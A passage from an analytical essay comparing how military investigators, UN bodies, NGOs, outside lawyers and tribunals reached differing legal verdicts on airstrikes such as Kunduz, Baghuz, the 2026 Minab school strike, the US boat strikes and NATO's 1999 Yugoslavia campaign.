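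The United Nations mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, had much less evidence. Its *Special Report on Kunduz Province* (2015) drew on 326 interviews about the battle for the city as a whole. UNAMA staff had left Kunduz when the Taliban attacked and could not return to examine the site, and the NATO-led mission declined to answer their questions about the operation. MSF's own review drew on sixty staff debriefings, as Common Dreams (2015) reported, along with phone records, emails and satellite images.

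| Investigators | What they could examine | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| US forces | The site, the aircrew, hospital staff, classified records | Mistaken identity; breaches of the law of armed conflict, but no war crime |
| UNAMA | Witnesses and officials, but neither the site nor the aircrew | A fully protected hospital; possibly a war crime, if the attack was deliberate |
| MSF | Its staff, its phone records, pictures of the building | No armed fighters in the compound; an attack that looked purposeful |

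A joint NATO and Afghan team also investigated, but its job was to determine facts without assigning blame, according to PBS's *Some in Military Suspended for Deadly Afghan Hospital Attack*. The team therefore reached no legal verdict to compare with the others.

Most of the disagreements were about facts. Afghan officials said Taliban fighters had been shooting from the hospital compound. MSF categorically denied it, and none of UNAMA's sources reported fighting nearby at the time of the strike. The American findings don't depend on the Afghan claim, because the crew meant to hit a different building. Even if true, the claim would not alone have made the attack lawful. According to UNAMA, a hospital loses its protection only while someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after the attacker has given a warning and time to heed it.

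MSF and CENTCOM also differ on how long the attack continued after the first warning. MSF said 30 minutes, while CENTCOM's times give about 19. In either case, the people who took the calls may have acted too slowly, and the US investigators found that several of them took inadequate steps.

The most serious dispute was about what the crew knew and intended. Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed "conducted with a purpose to kill and destroy", but he acknowledged in an MSF statement that the charity didn't have "the view from the cockpit". The US team had interviewed the crew and found no such purpose. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, in *MSF Investigation*, thought MSF's evidence showed how difficult it would have been to hit the hospital by mistake. Her inference was reasonable given what MSF had disclosed, but a crew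 without ready access to the no-strike list could make such a mistake more easily than an outsider would guess.

So the investigators with the best evidence were examining their own side. UNAMA was not satisfied that the official inquiries were independent or effective enough, and called for another. Even the US file of more than 3,000 pages has gaps. *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation* (2020) recounts that the ground commander could not remember the name of the Afghan soldier he had been dealing with and did not know who that soldier was talking to on the phone.

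UNAMA's one judgment about proportionality was that heavy civilian losses were foreseeable and should have ruled out the attack, even if the aircraft had been aiming at Taliban positions close to the hospital. The US investigators did not have to consider that scenario, because they had found that the crew didn't know the hospital was there. The two bodies therefore never weighed the same harm against the same advantage, and Kunduz can't show whether they would have agreed.

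### What lawyers made of one report

CENTCOM released a redacted version of the investigation in April 2016, and lawyers soon argued about it publicly. They were all responding to the same document, so their exchange comes closer to a test of legal disagreement than the competing investigations do.

They had little to argue about on the ordinary rules, because John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, had already announced in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) that the people who requested and carried out the strike failed to take appropriate measures to verify the target. He concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict.

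Just Security's *What the Kunduz Report Gets Right (and Wrong)* quotes the reasoning behind that conclusion. The crew saw nine people behaving normally but relied on the ground commander's assessment that everyone there was hostile. The aircraft had recently refueled, the target was not time-sensitive, and nothing threatened the convoy, so the crew had time to ask for more information and no good reason to fire without it. The investigators wrote that the commanders should have presumed the building was civilian because they had not identified it as a lawful target.

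The Pentagon's manual did not yet contain that presumption. It ruled out only attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds, and the essay suggests that the intelligence passed to the crew, though clearly unreliable, might have met that low standard. A US legal adviser who followed the manual could therefore have cleared a strike that US investigators condemned, even if they agreed on the facts. The writer nevertheless knew of no expert who would consider the attack lawful.

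They disagreed about whether the hospital strike was a war crime. CENTCOM said the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Human Rights Watch objected in *Pentagon Hospital Attack Report Falls Short* (2016) that no one was criminally charged. The Just Security essay rejects CENTCOM's reasoning because the ICTY had repeatedly held that a reckless attack on civilians counts as willful. US military law also treats a killing as murder if it results from an inherently dangerous act that shows wanton disregard for life.

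Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) traces much of this dispute to the word "intentionally" in the Rome Statute. Lawyers from common law countries, such as the United States and Britain, generally take it to mean purpose or knowledge. Some criminal lawyers from civil law countries, such as France and Germany, read it more broadly, so it may also cover recklessness.

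The post warns that the wider reading would merge two war crimes, attacking civilians intentionally and launching a disproportionate attack. Suppose a commander bombs a rocket store, knowing that the family upstairs may die. If accepting that risk amounted to intending to attack the family, the commander would be guilty whatever the military gain, and the proportionality test would no longer matter. Opinio Juris' *Thoughts on Jens's Post about the Kunduz Attack* (2016) agrees with much of the analysis but doubts that the two crimes would necessarily merge. One way to keep them separate would be to treat only unjustified risks as reckless and use proportionality to determine which risks are justified.

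Brian Cox, a retired US judge advocate, returned to the question in *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (Opinio Juris, 2020) and answered with an unequivocal no. In the second part of the post, he argued for excluding recklessness altogether as a basis for war crimes.

Even lawyers who think recklessness is enough could disagree about this crew, because international tribunals have used two definitions of it. According to the Just Security essay, some of the crew had voiced doubts about their targets, so they were aware of a substantial risk that the people below were civilians. Under one definition, a person is reckless if he consciously takes such a risk when a reasonable attacker would not; the stricter definition also requires that he be indifferent to whether civilians die. A crew that had doubts, asked about them and accepted a bad answer might be reckless under the first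 definition but not the second.

Nearly all the published disagreement among people working from the same document was about criminal law. People who write legal blog posts about an airstrike are self-selected, and CENTCOM's lawyers still knew more than they did because the document was redacted. But the redacted material could not settle whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Someone recording expert labels for Kunduz could write "unlawful" with some confidence, but whether to write "war crime" would depend on which lawyer had answered.

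### The strike at Baghuz

On March 18, 2019, Islamic State fighters in Baghuz, Syria, counterattacked the Syrian Democratic Forces, a militia allied with the United States. The militia asked for air support, and a US ground commander authorized strikes that killed civilians as well as fighters.

An air force lawyer quickly objected, according to The New York Times' *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians* (November 2021). He ordered an F-15E squadron and a drone crew to preserve their video and other evidence, then reported a possible war crime to his superiors and told them that regulations required a thorough, independent investigation. The newspaper found that no such investigation took place.

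The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, responded by ordering a review. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) summarizes the result. General Michael Garrett and a committee of 20 people, four of them generals, examined 124 documents, 25 reports, 29 hours of video, and the evidence behind the allegations that had reached the Pentagon's inspector general and the press.

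Garrett found no violation of the law of armed conflict. The ground commander was defending allied troops under attack and had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas. Information he didn't have at the time later showed that he had relied on inaccurate data, "through no fault of his own", so Garrett judged him only on what he knew when he authorized the strikes.

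The Baghuz lawyer reported a *possible* violation. An adviser should do that whenever the evidence raises a serious suspicion, even if he thinks an investigation will probably clear everyone. The lawyer may well have believed the strike was unlawful, but his report doesn't establish that he disagreed with the general who called it lawful.

They also judged different things. Garrett's main legal finding concerns one commander, who acted on confirmation from others, but the duty to verify a target covers everyone who plans or decides on an attack. If someone carelessly passed on bad information, the commander could be blameless even though the force as a whole failed to take proper precautions. Garrett's summary mentions "multiple efforts to distinguish civilians" but doesn't explain who made them or why they failed.

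According to the New York Times, a secret strike cell called Talon Anvil ordered the strike. People who had worked with the cell said it frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. This doesn't directly contradict Garrett, since the cell could still have followed the rules in this strike, but it makes the missing explanation more important.

Garrett also found the strikes "proportional". Since the commander had heard that there were no civilians in the area, he presumably expected to kill none, and almost any military advantage would justify a strike expected to kill no civilians. Nobody had to decide how many civilian deaths would be justified to stop the counterattack, so a lawyer who valued civilian lives far more could have reached the same finding.

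The two US investigations applied more similar law than their results suggest. In both cases the attackers wrongly believed they were not endangering civilians, and the investigators asked whether that belief was reasonable. The crew at Kunduz had time and obvious reasons to doubt it. According to Garrett, the commander at Baghuz had received repeated assurances, and an ally was under attack. The same reviewer could consistently condemn the Kunduz strike and excuse the one at Baghuz.

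Outsiders can test that reasoning for Kunduz but hardly at all for Baghuz. Annie Shiel, who advises the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), notes in *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* that the Pentagon released only a two-page summary. CIVIC (2022) urged the Pentagon to publish the full review. Without it, lawyers can't argue over the details of the evidence as they did for Kunduz in 2016.

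Accounts also differ on whether the military concealed the harm afterward. Human Rights Watch (2022) said the press investigation documented efforts within the Defense Department to cover it up. Garrett found missed deadlines and poor administration but no attempt at concealment. An insider quoted by Common Dreams (2022) rejected even the word "delayed," saying, "We believe there was no reporting." Part of the disagreement is over whether "reporting" means recording an allegation internally or informing Congress. Garrett says that the military received an allegation immediately after the strikes and began processing it, but never completed the steps that would have put the incident in its reports to Congress.

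### Counting the dead

Investigators can also disagree about how many of the dead were civilians. When the New York Times sent its findings to Central Command in 2021, the command acknowledged the Baghuz strikes for the first time. It said they had killed 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians. It left the other 60 unclassified, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Ynet News' *U.S. military hid airstrikes that killed dozens of civilians in Syria* gives the Times's figure as up to 64 women and children, which equals the four acknowledged civilians plus the 60 unclassified dead.

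UNAMA had treated uncertain cases the opposite way at Kunduz. It recognized that some of the patients might have been wounded fighters but, lacking evidence, provisionally counted all 67 people then known to have been killed or injured as civilians. UNAMA's approach would classify 64 of the 80 people killed at Baghuz as civilians, or 80%, while Central Command's confirmed count, based on the same evidence, gives 5%.

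Both approaches have some merit. Nearly everyone in a working hospital has legal protection, whereas a besieged armed group's last position probably contains many fighters. But a reader who sees only the two totals can't tell that the difference comes mainly from how each investigation counted people nobody could identify.

The standard of proof also affects what an investigation finds. UNAMA normally requires at least three types of independent source, such as a victim, a doctor and a local official, before it verifies a casualty. It could not follow its usual method in Kunduz, so it called its count preliminary. The US military relied mainly on MSF's figures for the same attack. Its investigation recorded at least 30 deaths, and when MSF later raised the toll to 42, CENTCOM repeated the new number but noted that nobody had independently verified it. The two figures differ by 12 because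 the counts were made at different times, not because of a legal disagreement.

These differences add up over a whole war, which may partly explain why outside groups' totals were often far higher than the Pentagon's. EA WorldView reports that Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command at the time of the Baghuz strike, called the command's ability to examine strikes afterward "extraordinarily limited". An analyst who reviews a video and a reporter who visits the families may both be careful and still reach very different totals.

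An outside investigation can also overturn the official account of who the target was. In August 2021, US officials said a drone strike in Kabul had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives. The New York Times found that it had killed ten members of one Afghan family. Two lawyers working from these different accounts would reach opposite verdicts on the strike, but they would probably agree if they worked from the same one.

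The crew at Kunduz misidentified its target, which according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff happens in most collateral damage incidents. If that pattern holds generally, investigators will usually ask whether an error was reasonable, and far less often whether a commander who correctly expected seven civilian deaths was right to accept them. When a strike causes the deaths its commander expected, headquarters has little reason to reopen the decision. Investigation records are therefore likely to contain many disputes about distinction and precautions, but few about whether the expected civilian harm was excessive relative to the military advantage.

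### Strikes that nobody reviews

Most strikes never receive two independent reviews, and many receive none. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, and two separate teams investigate the same ten and reach different legal verdicts on four. They disagree on 40% of the strikes they review, but that is very little evidence about the other 990. The overall rate of disagreement could be anywhere from 0.4%, if the teams would have agreed on all of those, to 99.4%, if they would have disagreed on all of them. The true rate is surely well inside that range, but the ten investigations aren't enough to work out where.

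The reviewed strikes aren't a random sample. The Pentagon learned of many casualties from outside reports, so a strike was more likely to come to its attention if survivors could reach a journalist or an aid group. A strike that killed a family in a town without a working telephone might never be recorded. Reviewers are also especially prone to outcome bias, because investigations usually begin with known deaths.

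The absence of a review doesn't show that a strike was lawful. In 2020 there were no public verdicts on the Baghuz strikes, although a lawyer had already reported a possible war crime. Central Command did not publicly acknowledge the strikes until more than two and a half years later. A database that marked unreviewed strikes as lawful would have recorded Baghuz as approved without dispute.

Strikes called off on legal advice are even harder to find. If a legal adviser persuades a commander not to bomb a house, there are no deaths to investigate, and nobody will ask a second lawyer whether the advice was too cautious.

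## Lawyers' published opinions on the Minab school strike and the boat strikes

A few strikes attract published opinions from dozens of lawyers. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Since September 2025, US forces have been destroying boats that the government says carry drugs. Lawyers outside the government have written about both operations, largely from the same news reports, images and official statements. As in the published exchange over Kunduz, the writers were self-selected, and many write for the same few websites, so a count of their opinions wouldn't predict how serving legal advisers would divide.

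### What is known about Minab

The school shared a block with buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the same base. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) describes how, between 2013 and 2016, the school gained its own fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. It also had a website, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly drew up coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images.

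Orenstein writes that three missiles struck the compound in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the pupils into an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit the prayer room. Airwars (2026) identified victims by name and recorded at least 157 deaths, most of them children. Five UN experts gave a figure of at least 168 in a July letter published by the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2026). None of the legal disputes depends on which figure is correct.

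The US government has been slow to say what happened. President Trump first blamed Iran, which doesn't possess the Tomahawk missiles used in the attack. A preliminary military inquiry then reportedly found US forces likely responsible and traced the error to the outdated entry. According to Lawfare, a general from outside the chain of command took over the investigation. An unnamed official told NPR that the general would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". Calling the strike a mistake presumes that no one knew the target was a school, but whether anyone knew is the question a criminal lawyer would most want investigated.

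Airwars notes that, as of June, the United States had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the naval base. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing the Pentagon to release the findings of its investigation (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike but had published no results.

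Leaks have supplied some of the missing information. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites The New York Times's account of an internal US report that blamed human error and cleared the targeting technology. The post questions whether anyone can separate the two so neatly, because the software shapes what the humans see. Two more damaging claims come from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, which has an obvious interest in spreading them. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) attributes to CNN a report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) reports that officials involved in the internal investigation said the military knew within hours that it was responsible.

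### One school under three rules

Orenstein holds that an attack aimed at what is in fact a civilian object violates the rule of distinction on its face, but notes that the United States reads a good-faith qualifier into the rule, so that a reasonable belief in the target's lawfulness is enough. Under both readings, the Minab strike was a violation unless it was reasonable to rely on an entry that had been wrong for about ten years. If the base had handed the building to a school one week before the strike, a lawyer who applies the rule objectively would still find a violation, while one who follows the US reading might find an honest and reasonable mistake.

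Broad agreement that the Minab school strike was unlawful is weak evidence that lawyers agree on the rule. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* says that directly targeting such a school when it contains no military objective is a clear violation of distinction. A US adviser could accept that conclusion but reject the reasoning behind it.

Orenstein finds that the strike separately violated the duty to take precautions. How much checking the law requires depends on the attackers' time and resources. Here the target was a fixed building in an area that US forces could observe, and ordinary commercial satellite images showed the school. He adds that the planners may also have breached the duty to take constant care to spare civilians with the second and third missiles, if they knew what the first had done or had programmed all three to arrive without any human reassessment.

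Proportionality is barely at issue. An officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility could have forecast almost no civilian deaths, and based on that forecast the strike would have passed the proportionality test. Orenstein objects to how the officer would have arrived at the forecast.

US doctrine places a judge advocate at each level of the targeting process to confirm that targets are lawful. Orenstein thinks a legal review based on the agency's outdated entry would not have revealed the error. If he is right, ten advisers could have reasoned correctly from that entry and all approved the strike, with no disagreement to warn that something was wrong.

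### Whether carelessness can be a war crime

The published opinions differ on criminal liability. Orenstein thinks a war crimes prosecution is unlikely to succeed on the facts known in March, because the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. He considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, since a prosecutor would need to prove only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it.

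In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). This standard of proof is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, so the "may have" in the title of Jeyaretnam's *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (2026) is fair. The mission said the United States had not answered its requests for information.

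Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission called the Minab strike an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. Amnesty International (2026) had described it similarly in March, but made that description conditional on how US forces had prepared the attack.

| | Facts assumed | Rule applied | Conclusion |
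|---|---|---|---|
| Orenstein, March | Outdated entry; nobody in the chain appears to have known it was a school | Distinction and precautions | Unlawful, but probably not a war crime |
| Amnesty International, March | Conditional on US preparations | Ban on indiscriminate attacks | If the conditions hold, must be investigated as a war crime |
| UN mission, September | Reckless failure to verify; no US response | Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime |
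| US officials | A mistake, with no deliberate attack on a school | None stated | No published legal finding |

Two critics found fault with the mission's reasoning, though neither defended the strike. Rona thought it could have said more to make a convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) also criticizes the reasoning, even though it calls the whole US and Israeli attack on Iran a crime of aggression and says both countries undoubtedly committed war crimes during it. This is some evidence that these lawyers' legal opinions don't simply follow their politics.

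The word "indiscriminate" doesn't by itself show which fault a lawyer has found in an attack. Additional Protocol I applies it to attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons that can't be aimed at one or whose effects can't be limited, and disproportionate attacks. A guided missile strike that hits the exact building on the target list doesn't seem to fit the first two categories. One lawyer may still argue that a force that doesn't check what a building is hasn't really directed its attack at a military objective, while another may argue that it did but was mistaken about the building.

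I think the gap between Orenstein and the mission comes mostly from law rather than from six more months of evidence, because the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed would not prove that anybody intended to hit a school. The warnings would matter more for command responsibility, but Orenstein considered that route unlikely to succeed without evidence that commanders had a specific warning about the misclassification. A general notice that target data were old is weaker than a message saying "this is now a school", but it is some evidence where there was none before.

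Lawyers had the same argument about recklessness over Kunduz in 2016, and a second clear case of misidentification has not settled it. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) re-examined the available evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* to decide whether the strike violated the law of armed conflict. A second part, Just Security's *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), followed a day later. Orenstein had rightly separated the question of a violation from the question of individual guilt, because a commentator who answers "was it illegal?" in one word could be answering either.

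### Whether the boat strikes are part of a war

Before any of these questions, the boat strikes raise the question of whether there was an armed conflict at all. Everyone accepts that there was one at Minab. The first boat strike, on September 2, 2025, killed 11 people by President Trump's count, and by the end of that year the administration had announced more than thirty strikes and over a hundred deaths. In a notice that became public in early October, the administration told Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict (a war with organized groups rather than another state) against drug cartels, and described suspected smugglers as unlawful combatants.

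An adviser who thinks the boat strikes are not part of a war has no distinction or proportionality judgment to make, because those rules apply only in war. Outside war, the rules for police apply, and they allow officers to kill only when it is necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. A cargo of cocaine isn't that kind of threat.

International courts usually ask whether the group is organized enough to fight a war and whether the violence has been intense or prolonged enough. The administration points to the tens of thousands of Americans killed by drugs and treats the cartels' conduct as an armed attack. Its critics reply that selling a drug isn't armed violence, even if many buyers die. Geoffrey Corn, a retired Army lawyer and former senior adviser to the Army on the law of war, told The New York Times that the government was shredding the legal envelope rather than stretching it.

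The second step in the government's position appears in a classified opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose views bind the rest of the executive branch. The Washington Post and The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the opinion treats the boats as lawful targets partly because drug sales pay for the cartels' violence. This is the same argument as the one about the People's Front's refineries. A lawyer who follows the ICRC would reject it even in a real war. One who follows the US reading might accept it in principle but would still ask what war the money sustains.

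Even that lawyer would have to decide whether the crew were members of an armed group, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, or civilians hired to drive a boat. If they were only hired to drive, their deaths count as civilian harm in the proportionality assessment and must be weighed against the military value of a load of cocaine. The government has not put a value on that military advantage in any public version of its argument.

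The administration has also told Congress that US forces face too little danger for the strikes to count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. This isn't a flat contradiction, because the two terms serve different purposes. But the administration is treating the same operation as a war when deciding who may be killed and as something less when deciding whether Congress must vote on it.

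### The survivors of September 2

On November 28, 2025, The Washington Post reported that the first missile on September 2 had left two men clinging to the wreckage, and that a second strike killed them. It also reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody aboard. Hegseth denied the story. The White House confirmed the second strike but said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered it within his authority and the law. Lawmakers who questioned Bradley in December said he had denied receiving any order to kill everybody aboard.

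The dispute about the survivors is largely separate from the dispute about whether there is a war. In a statement the day after the Post's report, a group of former judge advocates argued that an order to leave no survivors and a strike on helpless survivors are war crimes if there is an armed conflict, and that the killings are murder if there isn't. They were unanimous that the reported orders, if the reports were true, were war crimes, murder, or both.

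| | First strike on the boat | Second strike on the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No armed conflict | Unlawful unless the crew posed an imminent threat to life | Unlawful for the same reason |
| Armed conflict | Depends on whether the boat and crew were lawful targets | Unlawful if the men were shipwrecked and not fighting |

The law is unusually firm on the case at the bottom right of that table. The Pentagon's manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a "clearly illegal" order. Schmitt, whose Naval War College workshop often gave attackers the benefit of the doubt, said publicly that he couldn't imagine anyone thinking it appropriate to kill people clinging to a boat.

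The remaining dispute was about what the two men were doing. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, watched the video and said he saw survivors trying to turn over a boat loaded with drugs so that they could stay in the fight. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, watched the same video and saw two men in distress with a wrecked boat and no means of moving. Neither was acting as a legal adviser, and party loyalty may explain much of their disagreement. Still, it shows that watching the same video does not necessarily settle what happened. Cotton's description works as a defense only if righting a boat full of cocaine is an act of fighting, which depends on the earlier question of whether there was a fight.

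US forces treated other survivors differently. After a strike on October 16, they picked up two men and sent them home to Ecuador and Colombia. The administration still held that it was at war with the cartels. Outsiders can't tell whether the change in treatment came from legal advice, the men's behavior in the water or a wish to avoid trouble.

### Two cautions for outside experts

Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is unsuited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. The Minab strike supports his argument on criminal liability. Nearly nine months later, lawyers were still writing multi-part analyses, and satellite images can't show the facts they most needed: what particular officers had known and which checks they had skipped.

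His argument is weaker on the ordinary rules. Orenstein concluded within four weeks that the strike had violated the law, using information that has held up since. Once it was clear that US missiles had hit a working school and that anybody could have found the school online, classified evidence could do little to justify the strike. Lawyers could answer the threshold question about the boats almost as quickly, because it depends on the nature of the cartels' violence rather than on what a commander saw on one night in September. Judging quickly is a problem mainly when the verdict depends on somebody's state of mind or on a secret forecast.

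In JINSA's *‘Rules of War’ are Complicated, not only in Gaza*, Corn objects to law professors who call Israeli strikes disproportionate based on the casualty figures. He argues that judging the military advantage a commander expected requires knowing the mission, the enemy's situation, the available resources, the urgency and the target's place in the wider operation. Outside experts, he says, often lack both these facts and the experience to interpret them. He would give little weight to their opinions unless they explain their basis for assessing the advantage.

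That is right within limits, and it applies to a case in the UN mission's report. On the same day as the Minab strike, a US Precision Strike Missile hit a sports complex in the town of Lamerd and killed at least 22 people. Rona reports that the mission called this attack disproportionate because the US chose a weapon that throws fragments over a wide area. A reader can follow the criticism of the weapon without knowing much about the operation, since an attacker who could have used a smaller one has failed to take precautions, whatever the target was worth. But "disproportionate" also requires a judgment of what the strike was supposed to achieve, and Corn could fairly ask what the mission based that judgment on.

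Corn's caution barely applies to the Minab strike, because destroying a school with no military value gives an attacker no advantage to weigh against the children's deaths. It doesn't help defend the second boat strike either, because the ban on attacking shipwrecked people who aren't fighting applies however large the military advantage. This is consistent with his readiness to condemn the government's claim about the cartels, since he was objecting to a legal category and didn't need to know a target's value to do so.

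The caution also weakens the case for preferring military lawyers' opinions to professors'. Corn says that to understand why a commander attacked a given target, one should consult the military operator, "and not the military lawyer", unless the lawyer has enough operational experience. If he is right, a serving legal adviser who has had only one quiet posting may be no better placed than a professor to judge a bridge's military value, except that the adviser can easily ask an operator.

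### The independence of lawyers inside the military

Serving advisers usually have facts that outsiders lack, but their jobs may depend on what they say about them. In February 2025, Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks" to a president's orders. The former judge advocates who condemned the September 2 strike had formed their group in response to those removals. Their unanimity is therefore slightly weaker evidence of what military lawyers in general think, since people who join a protest group tend to share its views.

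A US federal statute forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with the ability of the Army's judge advocate general and judge advocates assigned to units to give independent legal advice. Similar provisions cover the other services. These laws don't guarantee that a lawyer who gives unwelcome advice will keep a particular post, or that anyone will follow the advice.

NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior judge advocate at Southern Command, which oversees military operations in the region, had disagreed in August that the boat strikes would be lawful. He was concerned that they could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose service members to prosecution. More senior officials, including Justice Department lawyers, reportedly overruled him. A Pentagon spokesman denied that any military lawyer with knowledge of the operations had raised such concerns.

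If NBC's account is accurate, the command's lawyer and the government's lawyers had access to the same secrets but disagreed about the operation's most basic question, so Corn's objection to uninformed outsiders would not explain this. Anyone who collected only the government's final legal position would have recorded no disagreement.

It is harder to show that the removals changed anybody's advice, because an adviser who softens an objection to protect a career writes the same memo as one who sees no problem. Career pressure doesn't silence everyone. In early 2003, senior lawyers from all four services wrote memos objecting to the Justice Department's permissive reading of the law on interrogation, although the administration plainly wanted a different answer. The air force lawyer who reported the Baghuz strike also spoke up. But there is no list of the lawyers who kept quiet.

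Removing lawyers can narrow the range of advice even if nobody changes their mind. If a command has ten legal advisers, and seven would approve a certain strike while three would object, two advisers picked at random would agree 53% of the time. If the command then reassigns two of the objectors and replaces them with lawyers who would approve, the split becomes nine to one and that figure rises to 80%, though neither the strike nor the law has changed. A researcher who measured agreement before and after might wrongly attribute the increase to better training.

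Commanders also influence advice less openly, including through how they phrase the question. *Can We Do This?* (Maurer 2026), prompted by comments from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, examines the role of US military leaders in addressing legal constraints. Its title is close to what the commanders in Jones's interviews asked their lawyers. A lawyer asked "can we do this?" may look for a legal way to approve the strike, while one asked "what is the best argument against this?" is free to look for that argument, so the two could give different advice about striking the same boat.

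## Courts and prosecutors: disagreement over the same evidence

Judges who disagree publish their reasons, whereas a legal adviser's objection usually stays in a classified file. The judges also work from the same evidence, so readers can often see where they disagreed. But few of them have advised on a strike. In a criminal trial they decide whether the prosecutor has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so an acquittal doesn't mean the attack was lawful.

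### The review of NATO's 1999 bombing

In 2000, a committee advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) on whether NATO's air campaign called for a criminal investigation. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and a combat commander would value lives alike. According to its report, published by the ICTY, NATO released 23,614 munitions and about 500 civilians died. The committee relied mainly on public documents and never spoke to anyone who had directed or flown the missions. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about particular incidents, NATO gave a general reply.

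The committee expected experts to disagree about which targets are military objectives, even before weighing the lives at stake. It thought everyone would agree that a munitions factory is a military objective and an unoccupied church is not, but that opinions could differ about railways, telephone networks and petrochemical plants that serve both soldiers and civilians.

The committee's own members then disagreed about the bombing of a train. On April 12, 1999, a guided bomb aimed at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge hit a passenger train crossing it. The airman controlling the weapon aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit parts of the train. At least ten people died. NATO said the airman had seen the train less than a second before the first impact. A German analyst, Ekkehard Wenz, argued that he had longer, but the committee thought that even on Wenz's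 estimate he probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

The committee members agreed that the first bomb gave no basis for an investigation. They disagreed over whether the second involved an element of recklessness, although they had the same video frames and technical report. All of them still recommended against investigating, so the recommendation alone does not show their disagreement. Amnesty International took a harsher view, reproduced in the ICRC's *Amnesty International, NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* It thought NATO's explanation suggested that the pilot had understood his mission as destroying the bridge regardless of how many civilians would be killed, which would violate both distinction and proportionality.

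The committee came closer to weighing civilian deaths against military advantage when it considered the bombing of Serbian state television in Belgrade, which killed between 10 and 17 people. It accepted the building as a target insofar as NATO meant to disrupt military communications, but called the legal basis more debatable if the aim was to stop propaganda. Assuming the target was lawful, it found the number of deaths "unfortunately high" but not clearly disproportionate.

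The strike killed at least ten people and reportedly interrupted broadcasting for only a few hours. The committee treated it as one part of an attack on Yugoslavia's whole command network, which made the expected advantage look much larger than if the strike had been judged alone. The committee didn't say how many deaths would have been too many.

The committee also disagreed with some of the tribunal's judges about how to judge repeated attacks. In January 2000, in the case against Zoran Kupreškić and others, the trial judges had suggested that repeated attacks might together break the law even if the legality of each one was unclear. The committee answered that lawful attacks don't become a crime merely because there are many of them.

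It concluded that in every case either the law was not clear enough or investigators were unlikely to find enough evidence. According to Amnesty International (2000), the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the UN Security Council on June 2, 2000 that she accepted the recommendation. As a result, no judge at the tribunal ruled on any of these strikes.

### Measuring intent in meters

The tribunal's most detailed dispute about targeting concerned Operation Storm, which the Croatian army launched in August 1995 to retake the Krajina, a region that Croatian Serbs controlled. General Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of the operation. His artillery shelled Knin and three smaller towns, Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac. At least 900 projectiles fell on Knin in a day and a half.

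In April 2011, a trial chamber sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison. It found that he had joined a plan to drive the Serb population out of the region, largely by shelling the four towns unlawfully.

To tell badly aimed shells from shells aimed at civilians, the trial judges identified the lawful targets in each town and measured the distance from each known impact to the nearest one. They accepted that the gunners had fired at the target if a shell landed within 200 meters of it, and counted any shell that landed farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. In Knin they found that at least 50 projectiles had landed 300 to 700 meters from any identified artillery target.

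Three military witnesses had testified about accuracy, and none of them had proposed 200 meters. The appeal judgment, published by the ICTY (2012), sets out their figures:

| Source | Weapon and distance | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
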